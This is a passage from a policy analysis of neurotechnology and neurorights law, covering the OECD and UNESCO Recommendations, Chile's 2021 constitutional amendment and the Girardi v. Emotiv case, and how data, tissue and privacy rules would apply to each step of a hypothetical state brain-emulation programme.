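The loss is smaller than the title suggests, because the two paragraphs under that heading were not about relations between states. One defended freedom of thought, especially where refusing neurotechnology might put someone at a competitive disadvantage. The other warned against uses that segregate people or set them against one another. Apart from a general objection to subordinating people, they contained little that would have applied to a state scanning programme.

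The list of values still includes "Global Solidarity and International Cooperation". In the draft, that value included attention to countries' differing views on acceptable use, to prevent abuse. A government that wanted talks on emulation could cite it, and it would suit that purpose better than the missing value would have.

### Assessments and shared data

Under the May text, states should carry out regular human rights impact assessments of any neurotechnology they "develop, design, deploy, use, sell, operate or procure". This duty would apply to a state's own emulation programme. The clause as quoted has no exemption for defence and is not restricted to health.

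An honest assessment of an emulation programme would take time, because it would have to consider where the brains came from, what the emulations might reveal about donors and their families, and who could be harmed by the work the emulations did. But the quoted clause does not require a state to stop if the result is bad, or to publish the result, so a government with a secret programme could keep the assessment secret too.

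Other parts of the draft would have helped an emulation programme. Paragraphs 87 and 88, which Bulgaria reprinted with its comments, encouraged secure repositories of neural data for research and fewer obstacles to moving such data across borders. A state could use other countries' data while withholding its own, as it could under the OECD's open science principle. The draft also said that states "should consider" guidelines on consent for using neural data to train AI models, though Bulgaria complained that this wording was rather weak. Such guidelines could be adapted to emulation fairly easily.

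### What has happened since the adoption

The Sociable lists several of UNESCO's planned follow-up measures from the May text. A readiness assessment will help a government judge how well prepared it is, and an ethical impact assessment will give officials a method for examining particular technologies. UNESCO also plans ways to evaluate national policies, an observatory to collect research and statistics, a network of experts, and a platform for discussions that could include ministers.

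None of this amounts to inspection. A readiness assessment would show whether a country had suitable laws and institutions, but not what its laboratories were doing. The observatory could be more useful, because its researchers are supposed to study the future effects of neurotechnology and its convergence with AI. If they published regular estimates of how close anyone was to emulating a human brain, a worried government might trust those more than a rival's assurances. But the researchers would have no access to secret work, and emulation is not among the subjects listed in the quoted plan.

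National action in 2026 has mostly been publicity for the Recommendation. In March, the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) and its Canadian and German counterparts released their brochure. The Latvian National Commission for UNESCO also has a Latvian edition, *UNESCO ieteikums par neirotehnoloģiju ētiku*. No country is known to have passed a law to implement the Recommendation.

China has been more active than most countries, though not necessarily because of UNESCO. *Consent in flux* describes three sets of Chinese guidelines, covering brain-computer interface research (2024), medical neurotechnology research with human subjects (July 2025), and ethics review for clinical research with interfaces (January 2026). The first two came before the Recommendation, and the third continues the same line of work. All three concern living patients and volunteers, so they would largely not apply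 to a programme that scanned the brains of the dead.

The shortage of laws after one year is unsurprising and does not show that the Recommendation has failed. But legislators who take it up will have to make the difficult choices themselves. Horiuchi points out that the text recommends tiered, risk-based rules without specifying the tiers or what would trigger a duty. Each government would therefore decide how risky its own emulation programme was.

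### The United States is leaving

The United States was still a member when UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, but the State Department had announced in July 2025 that the country would leave. The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026. The department objected that UNESCO promoted "divisive social and cultural causes" and had admitted Palestine as a member, but it did not cite neurotechnology as a reason for leaving.

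After that date the Recommendation will no longer be addressed to the United States, and the US government will have no duty to report on it. UNESCO will also lose a member that supplied about 8% of its budget, which may leave less money for assessments and the observatory. American scientists and companies can still follow the text. A later administration could also bring the country back into UNESCO, as happened after both earlier withdrawals, most recently in 2023.

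The United States has endorsed the OECD Recommendation, but China is not known to have done so. From January 2027, the United States will no longer belong to UNESCO, while China will remain a member. In a race between them, each government could then point out that its rival stands outside one of the two international standards.

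## What are neurorights, and what has Chile's amendment done?

Neurorights are rights that specifically protect the brain and mind. The campaigners behind Chile's constitutional amendment wanted the Constitution to recognise them. Since October 2021, the Constitution has required special protection for brain activity, and in 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered a company to delete a man's brain data. Chile has gone further than the OECD and UNESCO Recommendations, since nobody can take a government to court for ignoring either of them.

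Chile is unlikely to join a race to emulate the human brain, but its experience is useful because it has had binding law on neurotechnology ethics for longer than any other country.

### The two founding lists

The bioethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno proposed four new human rights in 2017:

1. Cognitive liberty. People may decide for themselves whether to use neurotechnology, and nobody may force it on them.
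2. Mental privacy. Nobody may collect or share information from a person's brain without consent.
3. Mental integrity. Nobody may harm people by altering their brain activity without consent.
4. Psychological continuity. Nobody may interfere with a person's sense of being the same person over time.

The other list comes from Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University. About ten years ago his team used holographic lasers to activate neurons in a mouse's brain, which made the mouse see something that wasn't there and let the team control its behaviour. According to La Prensa's *Cómo blindar la mente en la era de la neurotecnología* (2026), an interview with Yuste, the team celebrated, but that night he began to worry that someone else could use the method to turn people into puppets. He calls this his "Oppenheimer moment". He went on to lead a group of scientists, ethicists and engineers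 and to create the Neurorights Foundation, which promotes five rights:

1. Mental privacy.
2. Personal identity.
3. Free will.
4. Fair access to mental enhancement.
5. Protection from bias in algorithms.

Both lists mainly protect living people whose brains someone else wants to read or alter. Mental privacy is the right most relevant to emulation, because a good emulation would contain its donor's memories, but neither list covers donors who have died. (Whether an emulation could itself hold neurorights is a separate question.) The right to fair access might even speed up research, since a government could cite it as a reason to develop enhancement technology and make it widely available.

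### Does anyone need new rights?

Many lawyers think existing rights are enough. *Cognitive frontiers* (Radu, 2025) reports that the Council of Europe and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee each concluded that states should adapt existing human rights law to neurotechnology instead of creating new rights. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026) argues that a machine that read thoughts would threaten the right to privacy without changing what that right is, just as new weapons threaten the right to life without changing it.

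Yuste responds that existing protection fails in practice. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste (2025) argue in *Mental privacy* that the law treats brain data as sensitive if a hospital collects it, but not if it comes from a consumer headset. They cite the Neurorights Foundation's review of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology directly to consumers. All 30 took possession of their users' neural data, 29 kept unrestricted rights of access to it, and none adequately explained what someone could learn from it. Brain signals also include involuntary activity, so people may not know what they are giving away.

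That is good evidence of a gap in consumer protection, but a legislature can close it by adding neural data to an ordinary privacy statute, as several American states have done, without creating a constitutional right. Existing rights would also largely protect the subjects of an emulation programme while they were alive. A government that recorded people's brains by force would violate their rights to bodily integrity and privacy under most democratic constitutions, although the dead have much less protection, with or without neurorights.

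The Spanish legal philosopher de Lora (2026), in *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos*, asks why neural data deserve special protection at all, and whether they can identify an individual as DNA can. This is a fair question about an hour of headset recordings, but a complete human connectome would presumably be unique to its donor.

Critics also find the concepts vague, especially free will, since philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has it. The neurorights scholar Pablo López-Silva, whom Belisario and colleagues cite, complains that the approach confuses the brain with the person. An organ has no freedom or emotions, and the law gives rights to people, not to parts of their bodies.

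Supporters can reply that legislators have begun to agree on definitions. According to Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, neural data now generally means information from measuring activity in the nervous system, sometimes including inferences drawn from it. A court could apply that definition. But legislators reached this agreement by setting aside identity and free will, the hardest items on the lists of neurorights. The definition also leaves out the nervous system's structure, which UNESCO included and which emulation depends on.

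Another worry is that new rights will dilute old ones, and that the label "human right" may lose its force if every new technology produces its own set. *Neuroderechos y dogmática constitucional* (Pino Pino, 2024) quotes the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz as saying that "there is no such thing as a free right". Every right creates duties, for the state among others, and takes some decisions away from elected majorities. Ienca and Andorno anticipated the objection about dilution. They accepted that a new human right should protect something very important against a serious and common threat, without imposing larger burdens than necessary, and argued that their four rights met these conditions.

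Bublitz sees it as a drawback that a majority cannot easily set aside a right, but the same feature would let a neuroright slow a race to emulate the human brain. Such a right would restrain a government even when the public feared a rival. Legislators therefore have good reason to hesitate before granting one, and Chile's legislators hesitated.

### What the amendment says

Five Chilean senators, led by Guido Girardi, proposed the amendment in October 2020. Girardi, a doctor, had been working on the idea with Yuste since 2019, and the senators' explanatory text borrowed Yuste's five rights. According to Belisario and colleagues, legislators then had so much trouble defining terms such as "mind" and "thoughts" that they settled for a shorter, more general text. The final amendment does not contain the word "neurorights".

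The official gazette published Chile's constitutional amendment on 25 October 2021 as *Ley Núm. 21.383* (Diario Oficial de la República de Chile, 2021). The law adds a two-sentence paragraph to article 19 no. 1 of the Constitution, which already guaranteed life and physical and mental integrity. In the English translation that the Neurorights Foundation distributes, *Law No. 21.383* (Official Journal of the Republic of Chile, 2021), the first sentence requires scientific and technological development to be "at the service of people" and to respect "life and physical and mental integrity". The second instructs the legislature to pass a statute that "will regulate the requirements, conditions and restrictions" for the use of science and technology on people and "must especially protect brain activity, as well as the information from it".

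The translation has "use by people", but the Spanish, *utilización en las personas*, is closer to "use on people", the wording in the law firm Carey's summary, *Law No. 21,383* (Carey and Ossa, 2021). "Use by people" would suggest rules for consumers using devices, whereas "use on people" is about what doctors, companies and governments may do to someone.

Nobody voted against the amendment. The Senate approved the details by 39 votes to none, and the Chamber of Deputies approved the general text by 143 to none, with one abstention. Belisario and colleagues take this as a sign that legislators hardly debated it. The amendment may also have been easy to support because it settled so little. It leaves it to a later statute to set which uses of neurotechnology need consent, which are banned and what conditions apply, and it names no supervisor and sets no penalties.

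Pino Pino goes through the paragraph clause by clause and finds almost nothing new. He reads the second sentence mainly as a grant of power to Congress, and a very wide one. It would allow a law that kept children off certain online platforms, for example. The limits on that power, such as respect for life, dignity and integrity, were already in the Constitution. He also lists four older statutes that protect the brain or information about it. They cover patients' rights, personal data, organ donation and scientific research on human beings. (The research statute also bans human cloning, but it is about genomes and would hardly apply to copying software.)

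The best reply to him is in Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*. Privacy law may already have provided much of the same protection, but the amendment gives information derived from brain activity its own constitutional status. A later Congress can repeal a privacy statute by an ordinary vote but would need a larger majority to change the Constitution.

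### The unfinished statute

Alongside the amendment, the senators introduced a companion bill of ten articles and an addition to the Health Code to supply the missing rules. According to *Nuevos derechos frente a la neurotecnología* (Reche Tello, 2021), the bill contained definitions, prohibitions, limits on what people could consent to, and a part on the limits and obligations of the state. That last part would have gone some way towards defining what the government itself could do.

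The Senate approved the bill in 2021 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where it has remained. A bill needs the approval of both houses to become law, so the Neurorights Foundation's online timeline, *Neurorights in Chile*, wrongly describes the Senate's approval as the passage of a law.

Doctors and neuroscientists objected to the bill's very broad definition of neurotechnology, according to a summary by Belisario and colleagues. The bill would have banned neurotechnology for patients who cannot consent, such as a stroke patient in an ambulance. Critics said this could have taken brain-computer interfaces away from people with no other way to communicate. The ban could also have covered electroconvulsive therapy, deep brain stimulation and the monitoring that surgeons rely on during brain operations.

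Anyone writing a statute on emulation would face the same problem. A definition broad enough to cover a secretive state laboratory is likely to cover many hospitals too, which have more support in parliament.

Belisario and colleagues thought the bill was unlikely to be revived, but in April 2026 the Chamber's science committee heard presentations on it and scheduled a session with experts, including Yuste. The Chamber does not appear to have voted on it. Five years after the amendment, Chile still has no statute written to fulfil its constitutional duty to legislate.

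Meanwhile, the idea has moved away from neurotechnology. In *Neuroprotección*, the child psychiatrist Arab (2026) complains that Chilean science policy still lacks an explicit principle of neuroprotection. He worries about social media and AI, and wants a compulsory impact assessment for any digital technology that the state gives to children. His proposal would at least bind the government, but it would not cover a brain-mapping laboratory.

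### Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi, the amendment's author, was the first to test it. The American company Emotiv sells a headset called Insight that records electrical activity in the brain. Its software turns the recordings into estimates of things like stress and relaxation, and lets users control objects on a screen with "mental commands". After leaving the Senate, Girardi bought an Insight online, accepted the terms and chose the free licence, which did not let him export his own brain recordings. Emotiv kept them in its cloud.

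Girardi asked the courts to order Emotiv to change its privacy policy, stop sales in Chile until it did, and delete his data. He said hackers could steal the recordings and others could sell them or use them for surveillance. Emotiv replied that he had given express consent and could withdraw it, that he had shown no actual harm, and that it anonymised any recordings it kept for research, so privacy law no longer applied to them.

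The Santiago Court of Appeals ruled first, in May 2023. Girardi then won in the Supreme Court on 9 August. The judges found that Emotiv had violated his physical and mental integrity (article 19 no. 1) and his privacy (article 19 no. 4). They also found that the headset lacked some of the necessary authorisations and that the health authorities had never evaluated it. They applied the statute on scientific research, which has stricter consent rules than the general data protection law. They ordered Emotiv to delete everything it held on Girardi, and told the health and customs authorities to ensure that the device's sale and data handling complied with Chilean law.

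Supporters call this the first judgment in the world to uphold neurorights. Pino Pino disagrees, pointing out that the Supreme Court never used the term and mentioned the new paragraph only to say that it established a mandate of protection. Belisario and colleagues think the judges could have reached the same result with data protection law alone, where deletion is an ordinary remedy. They also regard the case as a performance to win support for the companion bill, since Girardi was not an ordinary consumer and knew what he was buying.

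The ruling is a weak precedent, although staged cases can produce useful ones. Chilean judgments bind only the parties, and a later court would learn little from this one about what the new paragraph means. The ruling does show that a Chilean court will act on a complaint about brain data and grant a real remedy, even against a foreign company and without proof of financial loss or injury.

But when the public health institute examined the headset in 2024, as the Supreme Court had instructed, it concluded that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv marketed it for research and personal use and not for diagnosis or treatment. The headset therefore fell outside the institute's ordinary powers. A computing centre running a brain model would be even further from what a medical regulator normally inspects.

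Chile's new general data protection law, due to take full effect on 1 December 2026, may fill part of the gap. It creates a data protection agency and applies to public bodies as well as companies. But it lets public bodies process personal data without consent to carry out their legal functions, so a government could give itself permission, as it could under UNESCO's "legal basis" wording.

### Would the amendment stop a public scanning project?

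The amendment binds the Chilean state, because Article 6 of the Constitution makes its provisions binding on state bodies as well as on every person, institution and group. Article 1, in Cámara de Diputados de Chile's *Constitución Política de la República* (2005), puts the state at the service of the human person. The senators had governments in mind as well as companies. Pino Pino notes that their original proposal presented neurorights as a key to fighting "digital authoritarianism". Girardi brought a protection action, a constitutional procedure that people can also use against a ministry. Nobody is known to have invoked the amendment against a ministry yet.

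If a Chilean government wanted to map and emulate human brains, the amendment would probably allow it to record from living volunteers, but only under a statute. The amendment's second sentence directs Congress to set requirements, conditions and restrictions, which implies that some use of technology on people will be lawful. A ministry would risk a protection action if it started without a statute, but would probably be safe if it acted under one that required consent.

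Pino Pino lists the limits Congress would face, including article 19 no. 26, which bars legislation from damaging a constitutional right in its essence. A law that let the army put electrodes into prisoners' brains would surely fail that test. It is less clear whether a law could let researchers reuse hospital recordings without asking the patients, or make brain scans a condition of some public job. No Chilean court has decided which laws would go too far.

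The amendment would do far less to protect the dead, whose brains would be used for emulation. A preserved brain has no activity to protect, and its connectome is information about structure rather than activity. Under Chile's Civil Code a person ceases to exist at death, so slicing and imaging a donated brain would hardly count as using technology "on people". A sympathetic court might interpret the amendment more broadly, given how broadly the Supreme Court ruled in Girardi's case. Otherwise, the organ donation and research statutes would govern brain collection, much as they did before 2021.

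A different Chilean bill comes closer to protecting dead donors. In August 2026 the Chamber of Deputies approved an AI bill that creates a right to "digital integrity", covering a person's image, body and voice even after death. Heirs could act if someone used AI to recreate a dead relative's image without permission, according to Inversor Latam's *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (2026). The deputies were thinking of fake videos, but an emulation that spoke in its donor's voice might well infringe the right, although one that did mathematics without speaking might not.

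Even a requirement to pass a law would slow a government down. Ministers would have to explain the programme to Congress, opponents could amend the bill, and foreign governments could read the debate. The requirement would most restrain a government that lacked a majority or was embarrassed by the plan. A popular government backed by a frightened public could pass the law in a few weeks.

### What has followed elsewhere

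The Chilean amendment has inspired a good deal of legislation, but very little of it restrains governments.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional amendment in Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil (2023) | in force | the state's own authorities, but not Brazil's federal government |
| Neurorights bills in Argentina, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Mexico and Uruguay | none known to have become law | nobody yet |
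| Neural-data laws in Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut | in force | mainly businesses |
| US federal MIND Act | introduced in September 2025, not known to have passed | would bind federal agencies, mostly to study the subject and issue guidance |
| Inter-American principles on neurotechnology (2023) | adopted | nobody (soft law) |
| UN Human Rights Council guidelines | requested in 2025, not known to be adopted | nobody (soft law) |

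In Latin America, the closest copy of Chile's amendment is in the constitution of the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul. It can restrain the state government and its universities, but not Brazil's armed forces or national research budget, which are federal.

The bills vary in how much they would constrain an emulation programme. Costa Rica's *Ley de Protección de Neuroderechos* (Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica, 2023) was still before the legislature in February 2026. It aims to protect human dignity in the development of neurotechnology "for therapeutic or medical purposes" and puts the Health Ministry in charge, so a strategic programme could claim to fall outside it, as it could with the OECD Recommendation. The bill would ban any commercial transaction in data from measuring someone's brain activity, but a state that kept its data or gave them away would not break that rule.

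Another article of the Costa Rican bill would require any intrusion into the brain with neurotechnology to be done with the person's *plena conciencia* (full awareness or full consciousness). The drafters presumably meant informed consent, but taken literally, the phrase would bar surgeons from fitting a brain implant in a patient under general anaesthetic.

Argentina's bill, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Ley de protección de la actividad cerebral, privacidad mental y neurodatos* (2025), has a wider purpose. It aims to protect brain activity, mental privacy, mental identity, cognitive liberty and neural data, and its opening article is not limited to companies or medicine. But it would do so by regulating technologies that can record, decode, interpret, stimulate or alter neural signals. That wording, like the OECD toolkit's definition of neural data, would probably not cover imaging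 a dead brain, so the bill might not apply to a laboratory until the laboratory needed recordings from living people.

In July 2024, Mexican Senator Lagunes proposed a general law on neurorights (*Ley General de Neuroderechos y Neurotecnologías*). A "general" law in Mexico normally sets rules for federal, state and municipal authorities, so it could have reached further into government than most. It does not appear to have passed.

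In June 2026 Latin American, Spanish and Portuguese data protection authorities agreed on a document calling for limits on neurotechnology. According to ElHuffPost's *Los expertos en privacidad coinciden* (2026), several of the authorities proposed banning uses such as creating "digital twins" of people who have died. They may have been thinking of chatbots that imitate a dead relative, but a ban in those words would also cover an emulation of a dead donor, which would be a far more accurate twin. The ban is only a proposal, but it comes closer to prohibiting human emulation than anything in the OECD Recommendation or Chile's Constitution.

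The Organization of American States has also issued soft law. Its 2023 declaration has ten principles, including transparent governance of neurotechnology, supervision, and access to remedies.

US state laws on neural data are modest in scope, but they matter because the United States would be one of the likeliest competitors in a race to emulate the human brain. Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, Montana extended its genetic privacy law to cover it in 2025, and Connecticut's amendment took effect in July 2026. These laws generally give people some control over what companies do with the data. A state legislature cannot regulate the federal government's own research, so none of these laws could stop a programme run by the Pentagon or a national laboratory.

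They could affect private companies that supplied such a programme, but only in part. Most of the definitions require measuring activity in a person's nervous system, so they would not cover a connectome from preserved tissue. Colorado's definition is broader. In the wording that Radu quotes, it covers data from analysing a person's "neural properties, compositions, or activities". A connectome describes composition, so a Colorado company that held one might have to comply, although the definition applies only to data that someone uses, or intends to use, to identify people.

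The pressure for more legislation comes from consumers and workers. Johnson (2026), in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*, reports that companies, unions and lawmakers in California were arguing in August 2026 over how employers could use data from brain sensors. Law360's *What To Know As State 'Neural Data' Privacy Laws Emerge*, a guide by lawyers at the firm Goodwin, presents the new laws as a compliance problem for industry. American legislators have been debating headsets in the office, which is a very different issue from a national programme to copy experts.

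Three Democratic US senators introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data (MIND) Act in September 2025. It would order the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, to study how companies and others handle neural data and to recommend rules, but it would not create a new right. It would also lead to binding guidance for federal agencies that buy or use neurotechnology, which makes it one of the few American proposals aimed at the government itself. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it by then.

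The guidance might be more useful than the study. If federal agencies had to justify their purchases of neurotechnology and account for the data, officials outside an emulation programme would know that it existed. But the executive branch would both write the guidance and run any such programme.

**Europe.** The European Union has no neurorights law, partly because its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already protects personal data more strongly than the laws of most other places do. Unlike the American state laws, the GDPR binds public authorities as well as companies. It does not mention neurotechnology, and Szoszkiewicz and Yuste say lawyers still debate how it applies. It also excludes the personal data of the dead, though member states can make their own rules for that data.

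In a 2023 declaration on neurotechnology, the EU's telecommunications and digital ministers committed themselves to a rights-oriented approach while strengthening the Union's competitiveness and its "open strategic autonomy". These two aims are compatible for headsets and implants, but they would conflict in a race to emulate the brain. The declaration does not indicate which should take priority.

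In 2022, the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected member states, asked its Advisory Committee of independent experts to study neurotechnology. The committee's 2024 report recommended, among other things, that UN treaty bodies write general comments on freedom of thought and on the mental integrity of people with disabilities. A general comment is an official interpretation of a treaty. It creates no new duties, but lawyers can cite it in national courts, and the treaty it interprets binds the states that have joined it.

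In 2025 the UN's special rapporteur on privacy went further and urged every state to pass specific laws on neurotechnology and neural data. The Human Rights Council was more cautious. In April 2025 it asked its Advisory Committee to draft guidelines on how existing human rights apply to neurotechnology, from design to use. That request was closer to the critics' position than to Yuste's, because it didn't call for new rights.

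Issuing guidelines on existing rights, instead of drafting a new treaty on neurorights, may help opponents of an emulation programme. A new treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and a government planning to race would have a strong reason to stay out. The guidelines would apply to treaties that many governments have already joined, including some that would never sign a new one.

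## Which steps of an emulation programme would the norms cover?

Suppose a rich democracy sets out to emulate a human brain before its rivals do. It has endorsed the OECD and UNESCO Recommendations. Its constitution has a paragraph like Chile's, its data protection law resembles the EU's, and its rules on human tissue resemble Britain's. No real country has all of these, so the example favours the norms. The science ministry runs the programme openly and claims no defence exemption.

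The table shows how the rules apply to the ministry at each of the seven steps. They are strictest when it takes a brain and when it records from living people. They weaken once the work moves onto computers, and hardly any apply to copying the finished emulation.

| Step | OECD and UNESCO Recommendations (bind nobody) | Amendment like Chile's (binds the state and everyone else) | Data law like the EU's (binds public and private bodies) | Tissue law like Britain's (binds anyone who takes, stores or uses tissue) |
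|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain a brain | ask for consent, mainly from the living | little, if the donor is dead | nothing, if the donor is dead | no brain without consent from the donor or someone close |
| 2. Preserve it | little | nothing | nothing | no storage without consent and a licence |
| 3. Image it | ask for safeguards on the data | probably nothing | nothing, if the donor is dead | no use outside the terms of consent |
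| 4. Reconstruct the connectome | ask for safeguards on the data | probably nothing | nothing, if the donor is dead or anonymous | nothing |
| 5. Build the model | ask for consent to new recordings | no recordings without a statute | no recordings without a legal basis | consent for surgical samples, with exceptions |
| 6. Run it | OECD definition applies, UNESCO's probably doesn't | nothing clear | limits on using what it reveals about living people | nothing |
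| 7. Copy it | nothing specific | nothing clear | the same limits as for step 6 | nothing |

### Taking a brain from the dead

Imaging destroys the tissue, so the ministry needs either a dead donor or pieces that surgeons have removed. Recital 27 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), excludes dead people's personal data from the regulation and lets member states make their own rules for it.

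The GDPR works largely by giving people rights over their data, which the dead can't exercise. Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells relatives in *Does the GDPR apply to deceased persons?* that it cannot take up complaints about a dead person's data. Some countries extend protection for a limited time. Estonia protects data for 10 years after an adult's death and 20 years after a child's, according to the University of Tartu.

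HIPAA, the main US health privacy rule, protects records for longer, until 50 years after death. According to the US health department's *Health Information of Deceased Individuals*, this period is meant to balance the privacy of surviving relatives against the needs of archivists, biographers and historians. That makes sense for medical files, which usually matter less as the people who knew the patient die, but a connectome could become more revealing over time as scientists learned to read it.

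HIPAA also has an exception that would suit an emulation programme. A hospital may release a dead patient's records for research solely on the dead. *Access To Health Information of Decedents for Research*, a policy of the Boston hospital group Partners HealthCare, lets a researcher get these records by giving assurances that the research is solely on the dead and needs the records.

Ethics committees have even less say over research on the dead. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the IRB Office, which runs ethics review, has determined that the Common Rule, the main US federal regulation on research with human subjects, does not apply to studies that use only data or specimens from dead people. A team there could slice and image a dead person's whole brain without applying for ethics review, although other rules would still apply.

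Tissue law is much stricter. The MRC Regulatory Support Centre's *Research and the Human Tissue Act 2004* (2019) sets out the law in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Removing tissue from a dead body for research always requires consent, even during a coroner's post-mortem. If the donor neither agreed nor refused while alive, researchers must ask a representative the donor appointed or, failing that, the highest-ranking person on a list that runs from spouse or partner down to friend of long standing. Taking, storing or using tissue without consent, or using it for a purpose the consent did not cover, can lead to up to three years in prison.

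American practice is similar, but without the ethics committee. Boston University's *BU Research Compliance Policy on Acquisition and Documentation of Post-Mortem Human Samples* requires either the donor's consent before death or the next of kin's authorisation afterwards for each donated brain, and researchers must follow any terms in the written donation.

These rules would stop the ministry from simply collecting brains from mortuaries. The British Act also requires a licence to store tissue, so a regulator would know where the brains were. This modest disclosure would come before anyone had a working emulation to hide.

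But the ministry could get brains without asking anyone specifically about emulation. The MRC Regulatory Support Centre notes that many organisations recommend asking donors for generic consent to future research whenever possible, because nobody can predict which studies will need the tissue. Someone who gave such consent to help dementia research may have unknowingly agreed to the first steps of an emulation. The Act also exempts imported tissue from its consent requirement. Checking that a foreign donor consented is only good practice, so a ministry short of donors at home could buy brains abroad.

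Lawmakers have dealt with a comparable problem in genetics. The British Act has separate offences for analysing DNA. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule*, consent forms for research on biological specimens must address whether the research will include whole-genome sequencing. A similar line about mapping or emulating the whole brain would be easy to add, and would give donors a chance to refuse a use that most of them have never considered.

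### The cubic millimetre called H01

The best example of these rules in practice is H01, the largest published map of human brain tissue at the level of single connections. The tissue came from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital had to remove a piece of her temporal cortex to reach the damaged hippocampus underneath, and the piece looked normal under a light microscope.

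*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Harvard members of the team quickly fixed the tissue, stained it with heavy metals and cut it into 5,019 slices averaging 34 nanometres thick. A microscope with 61 electron beams photographed each slice. Software developed with Google then traced about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses in a volume of just over a cubic millimetre. The aligned images take up 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes), and anyone can download them.

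As for consent, *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (Blakely and Januszewski, 2021) describes the tissue as "anonymously donated" by patients and of a kind that hospitals normally discard. That description does not show whether the donor knew that anyone, including foreign governments, would be able to study her cortex online. IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind MICrONS, also helped fund the reconstruction.

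*An in vitro whole-cell electrophysiology dataset of human cortical neurons* describes in more detail what consent can cover. Surgeons in Toronto removed the tissue from 35 patients during operations for epilepsy or tumours. All the patients agreed in writing to let researchers use their tissue and share the data, along with their age, sex and seizure history. This is much narrower than consent to emulation, but the patients knew that strangers would see the results.

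British law might not have required the H01 donor's consent to the research. The Act exempts samples from living patients if the researchers can't identify the donor and a recognised ethics committee has approved the project. This rule is sensible for leftover tissue in a cancer laboratory, but it would also let a brain-mapping programme collect fragments from many patients and combine them in a generic model.

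Surgery can't supply a whole brain, however, and tissue from the dead is usually worse than surgical tissue. Shapson-Coe and colleagues report that a short delay after death can leave the synapses identifiable but sometimes creates odd membranes that rapidly preserved samples don't have. The ministry would want to start preserving a brain the moment the volunteer died, or even slightly earlier. Starting earlier would be homicide in most countries, whatever the volunteer had signed, so ordinary criminal law would restrain the ministry more here than any text on neurotechnology.

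### From 1.4 petabytes to 1.7 zettabytes

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. If every cubic millimetre produced as much data as H01, the images of a whole brain would take up

1.4 petabytes × 1.2 million ≈ 1.7 million petabytes, or 1.7 zettabytes.

The images would fill about 56 million hard drives of 30 terabytes each. Blakely and Januszewski report a method that compresses such images at least 17-fold with negligible loss of accuracy, which would reduce the total to about 100 exabytes, or a little over three million drives. A ministry could not easily hide a purchase that large. It could avoid buying many of the drives by tracing each block of tissue as its images arrived and then deleting the images, but its staff could never check the tracing against the originals for errors.

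The connectome would be far smaller than the images. At H01's density, a whole brain would contain about 180 trillion synapses. If the ministry used 30 bytes per synapse, enough to record its two neurons, position and size, the entire map would take up about 5.4 petabytes and fit on 180 drives. This estimate is rough, because density varies across the brain and an emulation needs more than a list of connections, but it suggests that the data shrink about 300,000-fold between step 3 and step 4.

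The OECD's principles on traceability and security would be easiest to apply while the images were being made, because an inspector could find a building with millions of drives. The finished map would fit in a van, so a spy could steal it or an ally could receive it without outsiders noticing.

### Can a connectome be anonymous?

Anonymity removes the remaining legal protection even for living donors. Under recital 26 of the GDPR, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any of "the means reasonably likely to be used". The test takes account of cost, time and available technology, including future developments.

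The wiring in the H01 fragment probably can't be used to identify its donor for now, because an investigator would need a second map of the same tissue to match it to her, and none exists. Her age, sex, illness and hospital are better clues to her identity.

By contrast, images of a whole brain would show its folds, which differ from person to person, so anyone who had the donor's old hospital MRI could compare the two. The Human Connectome Project's released brain scans are far coarser, but its *Open Access Data Use Terms* still state that they "are not considered de-identified", because some combinations of data might identify a participant, and require users to promise not to try to identify anyone.

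Each person's wiring is almost certainly unique too. Shapson-Coe and colleagues point out that in worms with identical genomes, about 40% of the connections between neurons differed from one animal to the next. People vary more in their genes and far more in their experience, so even identical twins should have different connectomes.

Any remaining anonymity would end at step 6, because a good emulation could state the name of the person it was based on. A model built from many people's data might be an exception.

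In Europe, a dead donor would not regain protection by being identifiable. *BigBrain* suggests how few obstacles a scanning project would face. According to *The BigBrainWarp toolbox for integration of BigBrain 3D histology with multimodal neuroimaging*, BigBrain's makers cut a 65-year-old man's entire brain into 7,404 slices and put the reconstruction online. The slices were 20 micrometres thick, about 600 times thicker than H01's, so the images show cell bodies but could not support an emulation. A higher-resolution version would face much the same rules.

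### Rehearsing on animals

The ministry could avoid nearly all of these questions for years by working on animals. Neurorights apply only to humans, and the two Recommendations don't cover animals either, though UNESCO's 2024 draft acknowledged that animals in research raise important considerations.

Animal welfare law fills part of the gap, but it is about how animals live and die. European rules require authorisation for experiments on mice and other vertebrates, but do not cover fruit flies. The main American statute excludes mice and rats bred for research, although federally funded laboratories must follow separate rules for them. A committee might ask how many mice the ministry intended to kill and whether they would die painlessly, but would have no reason to ask what the ministry would do with the method afterwards.

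The norms could slow a race mainly at a late stage, because the ministry would not meet a serious legal obstacle until it requested a human brain. By then, preserving, imaging, tracing and modelling a mouse brain would have taught it most of what it needed to know for a human one. It might also have spent a billion dollars and be ahead of its rivals. A government is least likely to accept a delay at that point.

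A rule that applied earlier would have to cover the method instead of the donor. For example, it might require public notice before anyone tried to emulate a whole mammal. Neither Recommendation contains a rule like this.

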